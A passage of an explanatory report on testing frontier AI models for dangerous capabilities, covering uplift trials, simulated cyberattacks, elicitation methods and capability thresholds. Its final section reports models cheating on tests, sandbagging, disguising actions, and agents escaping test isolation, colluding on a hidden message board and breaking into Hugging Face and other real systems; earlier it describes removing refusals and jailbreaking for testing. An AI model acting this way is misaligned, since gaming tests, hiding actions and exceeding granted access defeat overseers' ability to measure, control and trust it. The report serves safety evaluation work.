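They later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they turned to this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. But other results also suggest that LLMs helped. The LLM group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. These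 models probably gave these novices modest help. It is unclear whether modest help crosses a threshold, because Anthropic's lower threshold refers to "significantly" helping without giving a figure, and Hong and colleagues note that the field has no agreed standard.

The researchers also had to lower the pass mark for producing virus after the trial had ended. They did so before they knew which participants had used LLMs, and they disclosed the change. A developer that needs to revise a pass mark could do the same.

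The paper's result was already out of date when it was published on 18 February 2026. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left in the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. Anthropic had published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 eight days before the paper appeared. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. A developer can reuse the method and the baseline, but it can't cite the trial as evidence that a current model is safe.

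### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Tests on simulated networks are quicker because no people have to learn anything. AISI's network, The Last Ones, imitates a company's systems. The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack, and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates the job would take a human 20 hours. The steps form nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so testers can also score attacks that stop partway.

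AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that an early version of the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

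The early version had succeeded 73% of the time on self-contained, expert-level problems. A long attack is harder because errors accumulate. A model that got each step right 95% of the time and could not retry would complete all 32 steps in only 19% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it would complete them in 52%. A small gain in reliability can therefore produce a large jump in completed attacks, although real models can retry a failed step.

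The network has no defenders, and the test doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. AISI can't say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

A failure can be misleading too. The early version couldn't complete AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an organisation that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. Testers could avoid this by starting some attempts further along the chain.

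### What ten runs can prove

Chance affects every run, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. If that rate were 26%, the model would still fail all ten runs about 5% of the time. When a model fails all ten, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 26%, but they can't rule out 20%. After *n* runs with no successes, the limit is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For thirty runs or more, 3 ÷ *n* is a good approximation.

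| Runs, all failures | Highest true success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The developer worried about stolen customer records can use the table to decide how many runs it needs. If it can accept a success rate of up to 5%, it needs 59 runs that all fail. Ten runs would be far too few, because an attacker may be able to try more often than the testers did. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all ten runs in about three tests out of four, but an attacker who ran it a hundred times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

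Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview succeeded in three and six of their ten runs, which is compatible with true rates anywhere from 7% to 65% for the first and 26% to 88% for the second. If the checkpoints were equally good and chance alone divided the nine successes between them, a gap of at least three successes would still appear 37% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they call a difference established. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed more than forty runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by that standard.

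The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, although the difference between 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 doesn't prove it. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Counting completed steps as well as completed attacks gives more information from each run. Similarly, by tracking 22 steps, Hong and colleagues found progress that their main measure had missed. But a hundred runs on one network give a good estimate for that network and very little information about others. In May 2026, AISI had two simulated networks, and only six of the tasks it used to estimate trends would take an expert eight hours or more.

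### A threshold that testers cannot turn into a task

Some thresholds don't specify a test to run. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

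To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI, although its researchers use AI heavily. It also has to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computing power. Measuring how much more work its researchers get done isn't enough, because doubling that work doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic has revised the definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases in which AI speeds up research dramatically but overall progress stays level or slows, because progress might then never accelerate sharply. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even under the older policy, Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence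 that a model had reached its AI-research threshold, and thought its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

By autumn, estimates of the acceleration were very close to the twofold threshold. Zinner (2026) recounts in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's August risk report put it at less than twofold. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures, but the estimates are too rough to distinguish that from 2. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

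On 10 November, according to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected progress as well as what a current model can do.

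Acting on a forecast makes sense here, since benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. But Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision. Anthropic says in its policy that it might add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder precautions. These would help because staff could act on something measurable before having to settle the harder question.

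### How OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is easier to test, though parts of it are vague. A model meets the threshold if it can build attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence behind the September classification. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.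 Experts then led assessments on a browser and an operating system, both well defended. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

The new flaws are the most persuasive evidence, because a model can't have memorised unpublished flaws. The evidence still falls short of the definition's wording. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, and doesn't say how many systems would count as "many". It says Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than working without human intervention. It also doesn't explain how much the experts contributed.

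OpenAI was probably right to apply the label anyway. If the label was wrong, it caused delay and some unnecessary restrictions. But if OpenAI had waited for proof that the model met every part of the definition, it might have kept developing a Critical model without the protections its own policy requires.

### Whether the stand-ins can be trusted

The tasks in all these tests may not predict the harm, and the laboratory trial is good evidence for this concern. Frontier models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet access to them didn't measurably increase the number of novices who finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both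 groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that sceptics make a similar argument about cyberattacks. They point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is weaker evidence, because the safeguards may have worked or capable attackers may not have tried yet.

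Tests can also understate the danger. In the trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and more practised users might have got more out of the same models. Better scaffolds could also raise the results. On AISI's networks, models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit.

Developers usually reply that they don't rely on any one test. OpenAI combined public and private benchmarks with work by experts, and AISI uses both short problems and long attacks. This is a good answer only when the tests have different weaknesses. A model might have memorised the answers to a benchmark, for example, but that wouldn't help it find new flaws in a browser. AISI's two networks, however, both lack defenders, so success on both is hardly better evidence of how a model would perform against a defended company than success on one.

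When the tests disagree, the one closest to the harm deserves the most weight, as long as it is recent. For a decision in the summer of 2025 about whether LLMs would help amateurs, the laboratory trial would have been better evidence than any question set. For a model released a year later, there may be results from the question set but not from a trial. A low score would be fairly reassuring, since the questions tend to overstate what a novice could do. After a high score, the developer would need to either run a new trial or apply the safeguards without waiting for one.

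## Getting the model to show what it can do

OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored zero on a test of long written answers about biological threats. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After they trained it further, which removed the refusals and improved its ability in biology, it scored above human experts on the same test.

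When a model's score is misleadingly low, refusals are the easiest cause to spot. A model can also fail because the instructions were confusing, the software around it lost its notes, or it ran out of computation. None of these problems would stop an attacker who set the model up better than the testers did. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers made a serious attempt at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

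*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target for testing at what a motivated bad actor could probably get from the model with improvements such as fine-tuning, better prompts and more computation. A test before release may last a few weeks, but the model may stay in use for a year or more, while many people will try to misuse it and share what works. The developer therefore has to estimate what a realistic attacker could extract over that whole period from a test that covers only its beginning.

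The steps below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

### Removing refusals and improving the instructions

Testers first need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Wallace and colleagues made one by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. This takes a developer little extra work, since it already has the weights and the training software. Outside testers often have to ask the developer for such a version. Without one, they can use jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) or repeat a request until the model answers.

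Good instructions take even fewer resources. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested an open model on 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. In the most effective of their five methods, the model read the record of its failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions before trying again. Each rewrite took only one more call to the model, and the method worked better than repeating the attempt with the same instructions.

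The model had solved 58% of the exercises in a single attempt. With eight hours on one high-end processor, costing less than $36, its success rate rose to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Almost any criminal could afford that. Part of the gain came from allowing the model several attempts. The exercises were also easy, so the percentage may not carry over to harder attacks.

### Tools, memory and the scaffold

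A scaffold can hold a model back as well as help it. METR (2024) found that the same GPT-4 model did noticeably worse in two open-source scaffolds than in METR's own simple one. One of the open-source scaffolds had performed very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran for too long.

A much larger effect appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. The games don't test dangerous capabilities, but the result matters for tests that do.

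| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over as the game goes on | Notes the model chooses to keep | The model's private reasoning, with long histories condensed |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran that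 comparison itself and had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed for it. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site The Next Web, acknowledges that the site's own coverage had mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

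In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the higher score would count, because OpenAI offers both memory features to its ordinary customers and an attacker could use them too. Astra's best run with them was also cheaper. A tester who used only the standard harness would have seriously underestimated the model.

### More computation and more attempts

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers raised these limits to between ten and a thousand times the defaults. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points when the limit went from 1 million tokens to 10 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling an already generous limit added only 0.3 points. On 71 self-contained hacking tasks, all ten models' scores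 were still rising at 50 million tokens.

Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A budget limit that was adequate for last year's model may therefore hide much of what this year's model can do.

More computation doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. Raising the limit substantially barely improved its success rate. Running out of tokens is a reason to try a higher limit, but it doesn't prove that the model would have succeeded with one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending. On a test of investigating attacks, however, the extra money often went to more searches after the model had missed the crucial clue.

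Testers can also use computation to run repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, it will succeed at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

| Success rate in one attempt | At least once in 5 | At least once in 20 | At least once in 100 |
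|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Testers don't know *p*, but they can estimate the result from a batch of runs. Wei and colleagues use a standard formula for this. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 2 successes in 12 runs and *k* = 5, this chance is 1 − 252 ÷ 792, or 68%.

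The simple formula applies to one task at a time and gives too high a figure when used on the average score for a whole test. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a model trained for hacking solved 7.7% of the tasks in one attempt. The formula would predict 14.8% in two attempts, but the model solved 9.6%. The test presumably included a few tasks that the model could often do and many that it almost never could, and a second attempt adds little on either kind.

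Repeated attempts help an attacker only if he can start again after a failure. Someone looking for flaws in a program on his own computer can try as often as he likes, but someone attacking a login page that locks accounts may get only one chance. Wei and colleagues therefore judge such attacks by the success rate in a single attempt.

The attacker also has to recognise a success. A hacker usually knows at once that he has broken in, but a novice with six laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of a model answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, which brought no improvement. AISI's researchers measured the value of feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't.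 The 9.3 figure overstates the gain without feedback because it counts correct answers that the model later abandoned. Testers should tell a model when it is right only if the attacker would be able to find out too.

### Further training

An unfinished model can look far weaker than it is. METR tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in areas such as programming and research. The version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions and use tools scored 5%. A later release scored 30% in the same kind of simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

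These models are old, but the comparison still matters for developers who test checkpoints during training. A checkpoint that hasn't yet learned to work as an agent may fail tasks it could do after modest further training. METR also took its result as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily make a well-trained model dramatically more capable, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

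Training on the dangerous task can help even with little data. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their model on records of just 33 of its own successful attempts, and it did better on exercises it hadn't seen. Too much training made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of trying many times. On the hacking test in *Cyber-Zero*, a model without the special training solved 2.0% of the tasks in one attempt, compared with 7.7% for the trained model.

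Wallace and colleagues went much further, imitating an attacker with technical expertise, a strong training system and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, gave it specialist biology questions, and had another model plant errors in laboratory protocols for it to find. The trained model outperformed OpenAI's o3 on only one of the biology tests, by a single point, and fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols.

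Even this much training can miss abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might perform better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human examples, or might need more examples than the tester has. A model may also underperform deliberately, which needs separate checks.

### Knowing when to stop

Testers can always try something else, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges, so they need a rule for when to stop. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least increase the number of attempts and steps until the score levels off, and then show that it has levelled off.

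*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from AISI, uses a numerical test to check whether a score has levelled off. The test subtracts the score at half the token limit from the score at the full limit, then divides by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) to estimate the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens at the current rate. The paper calls growth weak if that gain is below one percentage point. A model that scores 37.6% at 25 million tokens and 40% at 50 million has an estimated gain of about 8 points, so it is still improving.

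This test is strict. With five runs of each of the 71 hacking tasks, two additional successes in the second half of the budget would be enough to count as continued growth. Chance could easily decide a result that depends on so few successes, so testers should also look at the whole curve.

*Beyond Success Rate* recommends drawing the curve from completed runs, by checking whether the model would have succeeded under a lower limit, rather than doing a new run for each budget. This works best when the model doesn't know its limit, since a model that does might work differently under a lower one. A flat curve may also reflect a fault in the setup. The agent that Wei and colleagues tested often got stuck repeating the same command, which more steps couldn't fix.

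The test record should therefore include the curve, the exact model version, the scaffold and its settings, the limits on tokens and attempts, any feedback or further training, and the methods that failed. Another team can then see what nobody has tried yet.

### What the policies promise

The table compares the elicitation clauses in three company policies and the EU Code. The entries for Microsoft and the Code come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

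| Document | How much effort it calls for | Methods it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, now superseded) | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers | A model without safety training; at least basic fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The high end of what the attackers in its threat model could do | The strongest settings, almost no refusals and the best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if it will release the weights |
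| Microsoft | Extrapolated to the resources of the attackers in each threat model | Fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and groups of agents |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.2 | At least the state of the art | Adapting computation, rate limits, scaffolds and tools; fine-tuning and better prompts |

Microsoft's rule fits the purpose of the test best. If its testers have two weeks and the attacker has a year, Microsoft has to estimate what the year would add. But the rule includes no method for making that estimate, so two teams could follow it and get very different answers. The Code requires no guesses about attackers, and it becomes more demanding as methods improve. It could still require too little when the attacker is a government with a very large budget.

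OpenAI is right to treat any one-time result as a lower bound, but it still has to decide how far the model's actual capability might exceed that bound. It says it takes this uncertainty into account, watches for new techniques and reassesses as needed. None of the four clauses gives a figure for the effort required or the margin to leave.

### Setting the safety margin

The safety margin is the required gap between a model's score and the threshold, which allows for what the testers missed and what attackers may discover later. METR ran its GPT-4 experiments partly to estimate how large this margin should be.

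Suppose a developer has decided that a score of 60% on a hacking test would indicate a dangerous model. Its testers reach 40% with 50 million tokens per task, and the score is still rising by 8 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The developer thinks a serious attacker could use a hundred times as many tokens, which would add 16 points and bring the score to 56%. On an earlier model, a second team gained 8 points by improving the scaffold. Adding those brings the estimate to 64%, so the developer can't rule out that the model is dangerous.

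If the score had levelled off at 40%, the same allowance for a better scaffold would give 48%, which is 12 points below the threshold. The developer can therefore sometimes reduce the margin it needs by doing more elicitation.

The calculation is rough. A curve may bend beyond the range the testers measured, and a better scaffold may produce some of the same gains as more tokens, in which case adding the two would count the overlap twice. Past gains are also uncertain. METR's figure of 8 points came from two scores that were each uncertain by about 6 points, so a cautious developer would allow for more than 8.

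A developer can improve its estimate by giving the same model to a new team a few months after the official test and recording how far the team beats the original score. Repeating this with several models will show how much its testers usually miss. If the developer plans to keep improving the model, it also has to add the margin for growth between tests. The combined margin needs to cover only the period until the next assessment, unless the developer publishes the weights.

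### Whether maximal elicitation exaggerates the danger

Few criminals could do what OpenAI did to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a novice would probably lack the expertise to build some of their training data. If the threat model concerns a novice, a test like theirs may measure the skill of OpenAI's researchers as much as the danger of the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that always putting in more effort than the attacker would is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. An exaggerated result can also delay a useful model or restrict it for no good reason.

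The objection is weakest when the weights are public or stolen, because one skilled person can then do the difficult work and give the improved model to everyone else. People have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing an open release should cover a reasonable range of the changes malicious people could make, including fine-tuning.

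The objection is stronger for a model that customers can use only through the company's own service. These customers can improve their prompts and scaffolds and try many times, but they can't retrain the model freely, and the company can close their accounts. The developer could report one result for an attacker using the service and another for someone who has the weights. The first would help it decide which safeguards customer access requires, and the second would help it decide how well it has to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic's 2025 policy told testers to assume that both jailbreaks and theft were possible.

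Maximal elicitation can also support a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity even after the adversarial training, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The original score of zero could not have justified that decision. But the conclusion is based on the training methods OpenAI had in August 2025, and people who downloaded the weights can use newer ones.

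## When the model cheats, holds back or leaves the test environment

Good elicitation is wasted if the model doesn't do the task its testers set. The model may find a shortcut to a passing score, deliberately do badly, or reach systems outside the test. In 2026, one of OpenAI's models cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a measurement of its ability. That year, models from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

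### Cheating

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task the model obtained information about the hidden tests that would grade its work, and on another it found hidden code that set out the expected answer.

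METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats. This time it also used two other methods to calculate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

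The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how METR counts the same runs. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

None of the three treatments is satisfactory, and METR considers none of the resulting figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and gives a result far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

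METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on evidence from the company that made the model.

Testers find most cheating by reading transcripts, the records of a model's reasoning and actions. A program that checks only the final answer can easily miss it. In the ExploitGym test, for example, a model must attack software and retrieve a hidden answer. When OpenAI ran the test in July 2026, many agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) worked out the answer without carrying out the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's grader did not check how an agent had obtained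 its answer, so these agents could have passed.

A transcript can also show abilities that the score misses. If a model gets past the grader in a hacking test by exploiting a flaw in real software, it has failed the task but shown a skill the test was meant to measure. The tester should record both the failure and the skill.

Reading transcripts on this scale is difficult and expensive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 very long transcripts from the July tests. They had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and they spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents being tested had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Testers should therefore also keep an independent log that the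 model can't alter.

Models learn to cheat partly in training, so developers can reduce cheating there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or could easily have done so. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model without this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for training because of problems that included cheating and broken tasks. An evaluator who knows how often a model cheated in training will know better what to look for when testing it.

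### Holding back

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. To underperform only during tests, a model has to recognise when someone is testing it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien warns that some models may use this ability to appear less dangerous than they are.

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the gap between the rates can't be attributed to training alone. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs too often mentioned that it was being tested.

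The evidence is mixed on how much this awareness changes what models do. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test, and less when researchers increased it. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. The paper also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. If so, awareness is a bigger problem for tests of a model's inclinations than for tests of what it can do. A capability test could still understate a model's ability if the model has a reason to hide it.

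Testers can reduce the risk by making their tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an open tool that measures how easily models can tell a particular benchmark from ordinary use. A developer could run it on a new test before relying on the results.

Counting the times a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. Training can also make the written reasoning less reliable, because a model that is rewarded or penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such rewards and penalties. Anthropic tries to avoid them too, but found that it had accidentally used them in a fraction of its training runs.

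#### A contest between hiders and seekers

The best evidence on whether testers can detect sandbagging comes from an exercise involving AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five versions of an open model and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

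In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and labelling all three honest ones as sandbagging. In the second round it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It still got only two right, which is worse than guessing.

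Training did, however, work very well to *remove* sandbagging. A sandbagging model showed its full ability after the researchers trained it on a single correct answer to a question from the test. One example can hardly teach a model a whole field, so a large gain suggests that most of the ability was already there. But honest models sometimes improved too. One example might, for instance, show a model what form of answer the test expects. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that the model had been sandbagging.

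The reason for a model's lower score hardly matters for a decision about a capability threshold. The developer needs to know what the model can do, and the higher score is the better estimate whether the model was sandbagging or had misunderstood the format. The reason does matter when the developer decides how far to trust the model on other tests.

Training worked when the example came from the same test on which the model was underperforming, but not when it came from other tests. Training the model to refuse less didn't help either. A developer therefore needs at least one good example for each kind of dangerous task, which may be hard to get for a month-long research project or an attack that no one has yet carried out. Taylor and colleagues studied tests with clear right answers, and all their sandbagging models came from one base model.

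*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a newer method that may reduce the need for dangerous examples. It adjusts a few parts of a model's internal activity to match an honest reference. In eleven models trained to underperform, it recovered at least 94% of the hidden performance, about as much as further training did. The researchers could tune the method on school science questions and then use it to bring out hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects. But the right adjustment depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, which a tester facing a new model wouldn't know.

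A more basic weakness of this research is that the researchers create the sandbagging they then look for. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes the two standard methods as instructing a model to underperform and training it to do so. A model that had developed its own reasons to hide an ability might resist the same remedies, and Taylor and colleagues caution that their models may have been unusually easy to unlock. On the other hand, a current model that planned to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, which the trained models in their study did not need to use. For now, further training on the test task seems the best precaution, even if nobody suspects the model of holding back.

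### Leaving the test environment

#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of several models, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

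The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, along with a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were behind the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Many already had the right answers, but they thought the grader would reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Since OpenAI's grader did not check how answers were obtained, they gained nothing from the attack.

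The test itself encouraged this, because an agent with an impossible task and a large budget can do little except look for another way to pass. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and at least some of those turned out to be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

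OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage. Staff repaired the affected system and resumed testing without realising what the agents had been doing. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

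#### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. The tests took place in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

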